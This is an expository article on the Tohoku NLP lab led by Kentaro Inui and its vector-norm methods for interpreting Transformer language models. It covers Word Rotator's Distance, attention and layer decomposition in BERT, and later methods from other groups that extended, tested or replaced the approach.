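# Kentaro Inui's Tohoku NLP lab and its influence on interpretability research

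## Inui's lab, its partners and its students up to 2020

Kentaro Inui is a Japanese computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. He joined Tohoku University in Sendai in 2010 and led its NLP lab for 13 years. He now works mainly at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Several researchers who trained in the lab, including Sho Yokoi, Tatsuki Kuribayashi, Goro Kobayashi and Keito Kudo, have studied how language models work internally. Their work includes a method that uses the length of vectors to measure how much each word contributes to a model's computation.

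### Basic concepts

Interpretability is research on what a neural network computes internally and why it gives the output it does. This is hard to work out because a training procedure, rather than a person, sets the network's rules. It adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the data, without labelling what any of them does. A researcher can inspect every number and still not know which word in a sentence led the network to choose one translation over another.

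Most current language models are Transformers. A Transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in turn then updates every token's vector. BERT, a 2018 Google model that the lab used for much of its early analysis, has twelve layers in its smaller standard version.

Each layer of BERT begins with attention, the only step in which information from other tokens can enter a token's vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) describes this step as a weighted sum. An attention head transforms every input token's vector, multiplies each transformed vector by an attention weight between 0 and 1, and adds the results together. The weights add up to 1. Each layer has twelve heads that do this in parallel. Next, the residual connection adds the token's old vector back in,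 so the layer amends the vector rather than replacing it. Layer normalization then rescales the result to a standard mean and spread. Finally, the feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately, followed by a second residual connection and a second normalization.

The norm of a vector is its length. The vector (3, 4) is an arrow that runs three steps across and four steps up, so by Pythagoras' theorem its norm is 5. The same rule works for a vector of several hundred numbers. A vector also has a direction, and either the norm or the direction can change while the other stays fixed. When a model adds several vectors, the long ones largely determine the sum's direction and the very short ones hardly affect it.

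### Inui's career and the lab's earlier subjects

Inui earned his doctorate at the Tokyo Institute of Technology and became an assistant professor there in 1995. According to his MBZUAI staff profile, he was then an associate professor at technical universities in Kyushu and later Nara before moving to Tohoku. He was general chair of EMNLP-IJCNLP 2019, one of the main international NLP conferences, and became chair of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing in 2022.

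Inui moved to Abu Dhabi in about 2023. The biography bepress' *Kentaro Inui* says he led the Tohoku lab for 13 years, which gives that date when counted from 2010. Tohoku NLP Group's *The Center for Language AI Research has been founded* (2023) says he already held a cross-appointment with MBZUAI by 1 October 2023 and describes him as a continuing member of the Tohoku group.

In the second half of the 2010s the lab's students worked mostly on the content of texts and on tools for writers. Yokoi's publications from those years include statistical methods for finding pieces of language that tend to occur together, and joint work on the structure of recipes, the style of conversational speech and the similarity of stories. Kuribayashi first studied the structure of arguments, with a 2018 paper on annotating arguments about policy and a 2019 paper on parsing argumentative texts automatically.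 Kuribayashi then worked on writing support, including a system that turns rough drafts into fluent academic sentences, and also co-founded a writing-support company, Langsmith, in 2018. A Tohoku University course sheet, *Natural Language Processing*, gives examples of talks by lab members on the similar subjects of machine inference, automated scoring and chatbots.

The lab came to study language models through linguistics. In March 2019 Kuribayashi won a young researcher's award for a study that used language models as a tool to judge word order in Japanese. That August Kobayashi, still an undergraduate, presented work with Kuribayashi, Yokoi, Jun Suzuki and Inui that studied the models themselves, examining what information about parts of speech they capture.

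### Suzuki and RIKEN

Jun Suzuki was the lab's closest partner inside Tohoku. He co-authored all three of Kuribayashi's refereed papers of 2019 and four of the six international papers that Yokoi lists for 2020. They worked so closely that Kitayama, who took a master's degree at Tohoku in 2021, calls the group the "Inui-Suzuki Lab". Suzuki now heads the university's Center for Language AI Research, founded in October 2023, and a lab with its own students. According to its staff list, *Members*, last changed in October 2026, Tohoku NLP Group now comprises several labs, including Suzuki's and one that Inui shares with Keisuke Sakaguchi.

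The lab's outside partner was RIKEN, Japan's large national research institute, where Inui directs the Natural Language Understanding Team at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP). The team's page, RIKEN AIP's *Kentaro Inui*, lists its current aim as interpretable and trustworthy language processing, including new model designs with guarantees about their inner mechanisms. The team's aim before 2020 may have been different.

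RIKEN supported the lab in three ways. It shared research costs. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge funding from a joint research programme between RIKEN AIP and Tohoku, alongside a Japanese government grant. It also gave researchers a second affiliation, which Yokoi, Suzuki and Inui had by 2020. Finally, it employed students part-time. Kobayashi worked for Inui's RIKEN team from April 2022 to March 2025, throughout the doctorate, and the team currently lists Kudo as a part-time worker and Suzuki as a visiting scientist. Because so many people worked at both institutions, it is hard to separate RIKEN's results from Tohoku's.

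### The students' degrees

All four researchers list their academic records on personal pages. The table gives the year each degree ended and, in brackets, the supervisor the researcher names for it.

| Researcher | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokoi | 2015, Kyoto University (Hisashi Kashima) | 2017, Tohoku (Inui) | 2020, Tohoku (Inui) |
| Kuribayashi | 2018, Tohoku (Inui) | 2020, Tohoku (Inui) | 2022, Tohoku (Inui) |
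| Kobayashi | 2020, Tohoku (Inui) | 2022, Tohoku (none named) | 2025, Tohoku (none named) |
| Kudo | 2022, Tohoku (none named) | 2024, Tohoku (none named) | In the third year in October 2026 |

Yokoi began the master's course in April 2015, according to *Sho Yokoi*, after coming from Kyoto with a first degree supervised by a machine-learning researcher. In slides from a later talk, *文を超えた意味の計算* ("Computing meaning beyond the sentence"), 横井 (Yokoi) (2025) again names Inui as supervisor for both Tohoku degrees and adds postdoctoral work at Tohoku and RIKEN AIP. Of the four, only Kuribayashi, in *Tatsuki Kuribayashi*, names Inui for every degree.

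The other two records are less explicit. Kobayashi, in *Goro Kobayashi*, names Inui as advisor only for the bachelor's degree. Inui co-authored Kobayashi's main papers up to 2024, which suggests he kept guiding the work, but he moved to MBZUAI partway through the doctorate and the formal arrangement may have changed. Kudo, in *Keito Kudo*, lists a lab but no supervisor. Kudo's bachelor's thesis tested how well neural networks reason about quantities, and the master's thesis took up the same question for language models. Both theses came after 2020, so Kudo had no part in the lab's first papers on vector length.

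### Word Rotator's Distance

As a doctoral student, Yokoi worked on scoring how similar two sentences are in meaning, a standard NLP task in which the scores are compared with human ratings. The work used word vectors. An algorithm such as word2vec or GloVe learns one vector for each word from the words that tend to occur near it. *Word Rotator's Distance* (Yokoi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a vector's norm indicates how important the word is and that its direction indicates what the word means.

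The clearest evidence for this is in the Japanese version of the paper, *超球面上での最適輸送に基づく文類似性尺度* ("A sentence similarity measure based on optimal transport on a hypersphere"), by 横井 (Yokoi), 高橋 (Takahashi) and colleagues. They represented each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, once with the original vectors and once with every norm set to 1, which leaves only the directions. Removing the norms lowered the correlation with human ratings (multiplied by 100) from 54.16 to 46.25 for GloVe and from 72.43 to 63.20 for word2vec. They also tested direction on pairs of single words. Cosine, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, agreed with human judgements better than straight-line distance did on all seven datasets, for both kinds of vector.

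An earlier method, Word Mover's Distance, mixed the two kinds of information. It relies on earth mover's distance, the least total effort needed to turn one arrangement of goods into another. It treats each word of the first sentence as a pile of goods and each word of the second as a destination, and the transport plan that takes the least effort shows which words correspond. Word Mover's Distance makes all the piles in a sentence the same size, so "the" counts as much as a rare noun. It also measures how far goods must move by the straight-line distance between word vectors, which depends partly on their norms. "Animal" and "Persian cat" can therefore seem far apart merely because one is much more specific.

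Word Rotator's Distance changes both choices:

- The size of a word's pile is its norm divided by the sum of all norms in the sentence.
- The cost of moving between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

Once the norms have been used to set the pile sizes, every vector lies on a sphere of radius 1, so moving from one word to another is a rotation, which gives the method its name. The researchers also added a "vector converter", which applies corrections from methods for building sentence vectors to each word vector in advance.

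The new distance raised the correlation only from 62.56 to 64.66 with plain GloVe vectors, but from 61.42 to 79.20 with converted vectors. When the researchers first deleted very common words such as "the", the old and new distances did about equally well on plain GloVe vectors (71.34 and 71.13). Using the norm therefore has partly the same effect as removing a hand-made list of unimportant words, and the large gains also required the converter. On the main public benchmark, the best version scored 76.29, against 75.5 for the best competing method in the comparison. The Japanese paper cites an earlier finding by Schakel and Wilson that names tend to have longer vectors than function words, so the connection between norm and importance was not entirely new.

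### Explaining a prediction by similar examples

Other members of the lab worked more directly on explanation. They wanted to justify a model's prediction by pointing to examples from its training data. Hiroki Ouchi, with Suzuki, Yokoi, Kuribayashi, Inui and others, built this into the model itself in a 2020 paper on instance-based learning of spans. The model labels a new span (a stretch of words, such as a person's name) by comparing it with labelled spans from the training data, so a user can look up the examples behind each label.

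If a model does not work by comparison, researchers have to choose how to measure which training examples are relevant to a prediction. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compares these measures, called relevance metrics. A relevance metric takes two examples, each an input with its output, and returns a number. The explanation for a prediction consists of the training examples with the highest numbers. Some metrics compare the model's internal vectors. Others compare gradients, which record how the model's error on an example would change if each parameter changed slightly. A third kind, influence functions, estimates how much a training example affected the prediction.

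In a later project report, *言葉が埋め込まれた空間の形と言葉の意味の接続* ("Connecting the shape of the space in which words are embedded with the meaning of words"), 横井 (Yokoi) writes that gradients gave better explanations than internal vectors across many text and image datasets. The norm of a gradient mostly reflected how unusual an example was, so the best way to find similar examples was to ignore the norm and compare directions by cosine. As with word vectors, it helped to separate norm from direction, although here the norm was best discarded.

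### The awards of March 2020

Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing held its 26th annual meeting online in March 2020. Two of the 396 papers received the top award, and both came from Inui's lab. One was the Japanese version of Word Rotator's Distance. In the other, *ベクトル長に基づく自己注意機構の解析* ("Analysis of self-attention based on vector length"), 小林 (Kobayashi), 栗林 (Kuribayashi) and colleagues (2020) measured a token's contribution to attention in BERT by the norm of its weighted vector rather than by the attention weight alone. Yokoi was finishing a doctorate that month and Kobayashi a bachelor's degree. Yokoi, Suzuki and Inui co-wrote both papers, though Suzuki is not listed on the English version of Kobayashi's paper, which followed in November.

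The idea that the work on word vectors led to the work on attention is an inference from shared authors and dates. Both papers rest on the fact that long vectors dominate a sum, but neither cites the other, and the English version of Kobayashi's paper does not cite Word Rotator's Distance either. Kobayashi and colleagues present their method as a correction to earlier studies of attention weights, and the arithmetic of attention is enough to justify it. The closest thing to a link is Yokoi's project report, which covers November 2020 to March 2023. There Yokoi places the norms of word vectors and the norms inside Transformers under a single theme, the shape of the space in which words are embedded, but does not say that one idea led to the other.

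## Measuring attention by vector length, 2020 to 2024

The analysis of attention that won an award in March 2020 appeared in two English versions later that year. The short version, *Self-Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020), was for a student workshop in July and covered only BERT. The full paper in November added a translation model. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi, Yokoi and Inui then extended the method to the other parts of a Transformer layer in two more papers. Kobayashi (2024) presented the three main papers together in a February talk. All three study models that are small by current standards, chiefly BERT and GPT-2.

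### Splitting attention into one vector per token

To update token i, an attention head compares a "query" vector made from token i with a "key" vector made from each token j in the input. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights α_ij that add up to 1. The head also makes a "value" vector from each token, x_j W_V + b_V, where x_j is the token's current vector, and the matrix W_V and the vector b_V are fixed after training. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds the results and multiplies the total by another matrix, W_O.

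Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore move the last matrix inside the sum, which gives

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O.

The output y_i is a sum with one term, α_ij f(x_j), per input token. Most earlier studies looked only at the weight α_ij. The weight would be a good guide to each token's contribution if all the transformed vectors f(x_j) had about the same length, but a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing to the sum. The researchers instead measure the norm of the whole term, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, which equals the weight times the norm of f(x_j).

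An invented example shows the difference:

| Token | Attention weight | Norm of f(x) | Norm of the weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| "cat" | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| "the" | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

[SEP] has the largest weight, but "cat" contributes most by norm, with less than a fifth of that weight. The three norms add up to 1.10, but they don't capture how vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so the output may be shorter than that.

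The vector length ‖f(x)‖ varies in BERT. In an average head, its standard deviation was 22% of the mean, and in one head in layer 2 the values ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Most of this variation came from f. The lengths of the input vectors varied by only about 12%, whereas f stretched some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others in every head the researchers sampled. The method can also measure all the heads in a layer at once, by adding up a token's weighted vectors from every head and taking the norm of the total.

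### Attention to [SEP]

BERT's input has a special token, [SEP], after each passage of text. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP]. Their inputs were mostly 128 tokens long with two [SEP] tokens, so evenly spread attention would have given [SEP] about 1/64 of the total.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op" (no operation), which occurs when a head's usual function does not apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. They also found that from layer 5 onwards, small changes to the attention weights on [SEP] had little effect on BERT's predictions. They doubted that [SEP] collects a summary of the passage for other tokens to use, because over 90% of the attention from [SEP] tokens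 went to [SEP] tokens.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran the same Wikipedia data, 992 sequences of two paragraphs each, through the standard version of BERT. They reported that each sequence contained three special tokens (one [CLS] and two [SEP]) and, on average, about 10 full stops and commas and 109 other tokens. From layer 5 onwards, the special tokens and punctuation received more than half of the total attention weight. Measured by norm, however, the other tokens contributed far more.

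The attention weight and ‖f(x)‖ tended to offset each other. Their rank correlation was -0.69 for [SEP], on a scale from -1 (one always falls as the other rises) to 1 (they always rise together). It was -0.34 for [CLS], -0.25 for full stops and commas, and -0.06 for all other tokens.

This supports the no-op reading and explains how a no-op could work. A head's weights must add up to 1, so it cannot give every token a weight of zero. But if it puts most of the weight on a token with a very short transformed vector, its output is close to zero. Kobayashi and colleagues compare these tokens to a trash can for attention. The formula also explains the earlier result on BERT's predictions. Changing one weight changes the head's output in proportion to the length of f(x), so the change matters little when f(x) is short.

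The evidence was observational, since the researchers did not test the effect of changing the vectors. Later work found the same pattern in newer models. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) treats short value vectors as key evidence for the no-op theory, although *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that the direction of these vectors also matters in a Llama model.

### Common and rare words

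The special tokens and punctuation are all very common, so Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether BERT also gives other common words short vectors. They ranked about 30,000 words from most to least common. Because BERT's training text was not public, they had to reconstruct it to count the words.

Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the norm of the transformed vector and 0.06 with the attention weight, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors but hardly any more weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Vector length was therefore still strongly related to frequency among ordinary words, and attention weight was more related to it than in the full set.

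### Word alignment in translation

The second test was word alignment, which means matching each word of a translation with the source word it translates. The researchers trained a German-to-English Transformer five times from different random starting points. For each English word, they chose the German word with the largest attention weight or, in their own method, the largest norm. They then measured the error rate of these matches against a reference alignment.

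A translation model takes the English word it has just produced as input and predicts the next one. In one German-to-English example, the input was "a" and the next word was "student". The early layers attended mostly to "ein", the German for "a", and the later layers to "Schüler", the German for "student". An alignment could therefore match the German word to either the English input word or the predicted word, and matching it to the input word worked better.

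With that choice, the best layer had an error rate of 25.0 by norm and 29.8 by weight. The norm result fell between those of two dedicated alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0). The norms did better than the weights mainly because the end-of-sentence token often had a large weight and a short vector, a pattern already seen in BERT.

Picking the best layer normally requires the reference answers. But here the layer with the largest average norm also scored 25.0, so a user could have found a good layer without them. This shortcut failed when the researchers matched German words to the next English word instead. The layer it picked had an error rate of 83.0, compared with 41.4 for the best layer.

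The difference between 25.0 and 29.8 is not large compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.5 for the norms and 3.7 for the weights. A second model, with eight heads per layer instead of four, gave a wider gap of 26.3 to 38.7, but its weight-based result varied even more between runs.

### Adding the residual connection and layer normalization

Attention is only the first step in a layer. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the split to the two steps that follow. The residual connection was easy to include because it only adds the token's old vector x_i to the sum, and that term belongs to token i.

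Layer normalization takes more work. For a vector y, it calculates

LN(y) = (y - m(y)) / s(y) ⊙ γ + β,

where m(y) is the average of the numbers in y and s(y) is their standard deviation. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and γ and β are vectors fixed after training. Suppose y is a sum of parts y_j, one per token. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each part can have its own average subtracted. All the parts can then share the same divisor s(y), which gives

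LN(y) = Σ_j g(y_j) + β, where g(y_j) = (y_j - m(y_j)) / s(y) ⊙ γ.

For example, let the parts be (4, 0) and (0, 2), so that y is (4, 2), with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring γ and β, layer normalization turns y into (1, -1). Subtracting each part's own average gives (2, -2) and (-1, 1), which also add up to (1, -1). The split is exact, but s(y) depends on the whole vector, so changing one token can alter the terms of all the others.

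### The mixing ratio

With this split, Kobayashi and colleagues could compare how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens and how much from the token itself. They add up all the terms from other tokens and take the norm of the result, which measures context mixing. They do the same for the token's own terms, from its attention to itself and from the residual connection. The mixing ratio is

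r = (norm of the context part) / (norm of the context part + norm of the token's own part).

They left out β because it is the same for every input. The table lists the average ratio under five measures for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a similar model trained differently.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention, by norm | 85.2% | 84.4% |
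| Attention weights and residual connection, assumed equal | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Attention and residual connection, by norm | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Attention, residual connection and layer normalization, by norm | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The third measure comes from earlier work by Abnar and Zuidema, who assumed that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, so its result of 48.6% is half of 97.1%. When the researchers measured the vectors instead, the ratio was less than half as large, because the residual connection's vectors are much longer than those attention produces.

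The low ratio was stable across most of the 32 models they tested. In 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, it averaged 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. It stayed between 18% and 19% when BERT-base processed film reviews, news or a mixture of other genres. Models with fewer layers had higher ratios, with 37.3% for the two-layer BERT-tiny and 14.9% for the 24-layer BERT-large.

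The researchers give three reasons for the low ratio. First, the transformation f tends to shrink vectors. By a rough estimate, it multiplied their length by 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large, but by 1.86 in BERT-tiny. Second, attention puts much of its weight on vectors that are already short. Third, the multiplier γ in layer normalization reduces the attention part further. The first reason does not hold for every model. In RoBERTa-base, f lengthened vectors by an estimated factor of 1.30, yet the model's mixing ratio was lower than BERT-base's.

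The result may explain why other researchers could remove or overwrite many of the attention patterns in Transformers with little loss of performance. It also fits BERT's training, which hides some words behind a [MASK] token for the model to recover but leaves most words visible, so BERT only has to reproduce them. In the middle and later layers, [MASK] had a mixing ratio of 19–30%, compared with 15–20% overall. Context can still matter to the final output even if the ratio in one layer is low, because mixing accumulates across layers.

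Mixing also varied with word frequency in BERT-base, where common words took in more context than rare ones, with a correlation of -0.54 between frequency rank and mixing ratio. Kobayashi and colleagues compare this with older word vectors, in which the norm indicates a word's importance, and cite Word Rotator's Distance. Layer normalization limits how far the norm can indicate importance in BERT, so they suggest that BERT reflects it in the mixing ratio instead. This comparison is a direct published link between the lab's two lines of work on norms, although Kobayashi and colleagues do not say that one led to the other.

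The frequency result was the only main finding that did not hold across model sizes. The correlation was stronger in BERT-large (-0.71), close to zero in BERT-medium, and positive in the three smallest models.

### The problem of the feed-forward network

The remaining part of the layer was the feed-forward network, which contains about two-thirds of a typical layer's parameters. It cannot bring in information from other tokens, but attention has already mixed several tokens into each vector it receives, and the network can strengthen one token's share and weaken another's. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues set out to measure this effect in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023), a spotlight presentation at ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

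The network multiplies a vector by one matrix, applies an activation function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The matrix multiplications are easy to split into contributions from each token, but the activation function is not linear, so applying it to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each part and then adding. For example, an activation function called ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. If one token contributes 3 and another -2, applying ReLU to the total gives 1, while applying it to each part gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. BERT uses a smoother function, GELU, which causes the same problem.

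The researchers solved this with integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and others published in 2017. It raises all the inputs together from zero to their actual values and credits each input with its share of the change in output along the way. The formula for input x_j is

x_j × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂x_j)(t x_1, …, t x_n) dt,

where F adds up the n inputs and applies the activation function, and t runs from 0 to 1. The shares always add up to the output, provided that the function gives 0 for an input of 0, as GELU and ReLU do. Because F depends only on the total, the method in effect divides the output in proportion to the inputs. In the ReLU example, the two tokens receive 3 and -2, which add up to the correct output of 1. The researchers do this for every number in the vector, apply the second matrix to each token's share and take the norm.

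Other ways of dividing the output would also add up correctly. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. They would give the two tokens 2 and -1. Kobayashi and colleagues compared Shapley values with integrated gradients on BERT-tiny, using ten short inputs, and got similar results. Shapley values took more than 15 minutes to compute for an input of 15 tokens, while integrated gradients took less than a second.

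### Which word combinations the network strengthens

The experiments covered 11 models of the BERT and RoBERTa families and two models that predict the next word, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and OPT with 125 million. For each step in a layer, the researchers made an attention map, a grid of every input token's contribution to every output token. They scored the change between two maps as 1 minus their rank correlation, so a score of 0 means the order of the contributions stayed the same.

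The feed-forward network changed the maps by an average of 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The change was largest in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2.

To find out which combinations of tokens the network strengthened, they subtracted the map before this step from the map after it. One of the researchers then sorted the 50 most strengthened pairs in each layer into categories, which included:

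- pieces of one word, such as "stud" and "ents"
- compound nouns, such as "soap" and "opera"
- common expressions, such as "rather" and "than"
- names, such as "Marshall" and "Islands"
- two occurrences of the same word.

Pieces of words were common in the early layers, and repeated words appeared often in BERT's layer 11. In BERT-base, the strengthening correlated only weakly with a standard measure of co-occurrence (0.06 to 0.14), so the network was not simply strengthening words that often occur together. The categories are tentative because they rest on one person's labels for the most extreme pairs.

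### How neighbouring components cancel the effect

The next two steps undid much of this change. The residual connection added back the vector from before the feed-forward network, and in most layers that vector was more than twice as long as the network's output. The contributions therefore moved back towards their earlier pattern. This effect was weaker in BERT's layers 10 and 11 and GPT-2's early layers, where the feed-forward network had changed the maps most.

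Layer normalization then reduced the change further, because its multiplier γ tended to be small at the few positions in the vector where the feed-forward network's output was unusually large. Those positions produced most of the network's effect on the maps. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1% of positions with the smallest γ, the average effect fell by more than half in BERT, to 0.09, and to almost nothing in GPT-2, at 0.02.

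The researchers suggest that some of the processing inside a Transformer layer is redundant. Their measure supports this only for context mixing, because it records how much each token contributes, not what information the feed-forward network adds. The network could add a fact that the model needs without changing the balance between tokens. The method's running time also rose steeply with text length and model size, so the researchers expected it to require a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters.

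## How other researchers used, tested and changed the method, 2022 to 2026

The three norm papers analyse one layer at a time, but explaining a model's answer requires knowing which input words affected the final output. From 2022, researchers outside the lab extended the norms to whole models, tested them against other measures and proposed replacements. Others found short vectors like those of [SEP] in much larger models, and these vectors became a subject of research on attention sinks.

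### GlobEnc

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extended the 2021 version of the method, which stops after a layer's first normalization, to include the second residual connection and the second normalization. It left out the direct effect of the feed-forward network because the network's activation function rules out a simple split.

They then combined the layers by rollout, a technique that Abnar and Zuidema had proposed for attention weights. Rollout treats each layer's contributions as a grid of shares and multiplies the grids together. If 30% of token A's new vector in layer 2 comes from token B, and 40% of B's new vector in layer 1 came from token C, then C contributes 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, to A through B. Rollout adds up the contributions along all such paths from each input token to [CLS], the special token whose final vector BERT uses to classify a text.

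The researchers compared the results with gradient saliency, which scores each input token by how much the model's output changes when the token's vector changes. The table gives the average rank correlation for BERT on three classification tasks.

| Measure, combined by rollout | Film reviews | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | -0.11 | -0.06 | 0.12 |
| Norms, attention only (2020) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
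| Norms with residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms with residual connection and first normalization (2021) | -0.21 | -0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Norms did much better than weights, and including the residual connection improved the results further. Adding only the first normalization, as in the 2021 paper, removed the gain, and adding the second restored it. The 2021 measure may describe the first half of a layer correctly but still be misleading about the whole model.

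### Vectors that cancel

A vector's norm measures its length but not its direction, so a norm-based analysis doesn't show when vectors cancel. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (-2.9, 0) are both long, so the analysis counts both tokens as large contributors, even though the vectors add up to only (0.1, 0). If a third token adds (0, 1), the total is (0.1, 1). The third token largely determines this total, even though its vector is the shortest.

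ALTI, which Ferrando and others published in 2022, replaces the norm with the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors' entries. It measures this distance from each token's vector to the summed output and treats a closer vector as a larger contribution. Like GlobEnc, ALTI combines layers by rollout.

*Contribution Weights* proposes another solution, which measures how far each vector points in the direction of the output. In the notation used for the norm method, the score is

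c_ij = (α_ij f(x_j) · y_i) / ‖y_i‖²,

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The scores add up to 1, and a negative score means that a token works against the output. For the three vectors above, the measures give:

| Vector | Norm | Manhattan distance to the sum | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.30 |
| (-2.9, 0) | 2.9 | 4.0 | -0.29 |
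| (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

Both newer measures pick out the third token. But ALTI's distances for the first two tokens are almost the same, so they do not show that one vector supports the output and the other opposes it.

The paper that introduced contribution weights compared them with attention weights and the 2020 norm score on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The first test set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. A good measure should find the tokens whose removal does the most damage. Contribution weights did best, followed by the norm score and then attention weights. The order was the same when the lowest-scoring tokens were removed, which should do little damage if the measure is good.

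### Value Zeroing

A more direct way to measure a token's contribution is to take it away and see what changes. Mohebbi and others did this in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) with a method called Value Zeroing. To find out how much token i depends on token j in a given layer, they:

1. replace j's value vector with zeros in every attention head, leaving the queries, keys and attention weights as they were
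2. run the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network
3. compare i's new output vector with the original by cosine distance.

Deleting the word from the input would also change the attention weights, so the result would mix two effects. The researchers justify their choice of cosine distance by citing 2020 work by Yokoi and colleagues and the Sendai lab's comparison of similarity-based explanations.

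They tested the method on grammatical agreement, where one word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the model must choose "do" over "does" because "pictures" is plural. They took 4,276 such items from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that test grammar, then fine-tuned on half and evaluated on the other half. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time before fine-tuning, so it must have used the decisive word somehow.

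Attention weights gave that word less credit than random scores did. The 2020 norms gave it much more credit, but the 2021 extension made it seem that BERT hardly used the word. Value Zeroing gave it the most credit of the methods that track mixing between tokens.

The researchers also checked the scores against evidence from the model in two further tests. First, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from each layer's [MASK] vector whether the answer was singular or plural. A good measure should score the decisive word higher in layers where the probe is more accurate. Second, they replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded the drop in the probability of the right answer. The table shows the rank correlations for BERT before fine-tuning.

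| Measure | With the probe's success | With the effect of blanking out a word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | -0.10 |
| Norms, attention only (2020) | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Norms with residual connection and first normalization (2021) | 0.12 | -0.08 |
| GlobEnc | -0.01 | -0.01 |
| ALTI | -0.01 | 0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The first column scores each layer separately, so GlobEnc and ALTI appear there without rollout. The second column uses rollout for all six measures.

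Value Zeroing came first in both tests, but its lead over the 2020 norms is modest. The probe comparison uses only twelve layers, and a correlation of 0.26 leaves most of the effect of blanking out a word unexplained. The blanking test may also favour Value Zeroing, because the test and the method both remove something and measure the change.

GlobEnc scored above 0.7 against gradient saliency but about zero in this test, which shows how much the results depend on the standard used. Mohebbi and others argue that gradients are a poor standard because different gradient methods often disagree, and they recommend tasks where the relevant word is known in advance.

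### The mixing ratio and the missing half of the layer

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also disputes the 2021 finding that BERT mostly preserves each token's vector. The mixing ratio counts everything that arrives through the residual connection as the token's own contribution, but after the first layer this includes information from other tokens. The ratio is still valid as a measure of how much new context one layer adds, but the 18.8% figure should not be read as the share of context in BERT's vectors.

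The other complaint was that the 2021 method left out the second half of the layer. The 2023 feed-forward paper largely fixes this by covering it. Its main experiments measure how the feed-forward network changes the contribution maps, so they do not show whether the complete maps predict the effect of blanking out a word better than the 2021 maps do.

Some disagreement is also to be expected, because dividing up an output and removing an input measure different things whenever the function is not linear. In the earlier ReLU example, integrated gradients credit the first token with 3, but removing that token lowers the output by only 1, from 1 to 0, because ReLU turns the other token's -2 into 0.

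### Explaining a model's final output

In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024) use a much simpler norm, the length of a token's input vector before any layer has processed it. They multiply this length by a score, which they get by applying the model's final classifier to each token's final-layer vector instead of only to [CLS]. This assumes that the final-layer vector still reflects the original word, and they cite the 2021 finding on preservation in support. They base their use of input norms on separate work connecting a word vector's length to the information the word carries.

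The method needs no gradients and works on different kinds of models. When the researchers removed the words it ranked highest from film reviews, the probability Llama 2 gave to its original answer fell by an average of 0.341, compared with 0.220 for integrated gradients and 0.256 when words were removed in random order. The output score alone also produced a fall of 0.341, so the norm added nothing for Llama 2. In BERT, including the norm increased the fall from 0.364 to 0.423.

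DecompX, a 2023 successor to GlobEnc, did better still on BERT, at 0.574. It approximates the activation function to split the feed-forward network's output, and it passes the split vectors from layer to layer, so it doesn't need rollout. Abbasi and colleagues did not run it on Llama 2 because it depends on BERT's design. The BERT result is strong evidence for splitting vectors, but this dependence on a particular model's design is the approach's main practical drawback.

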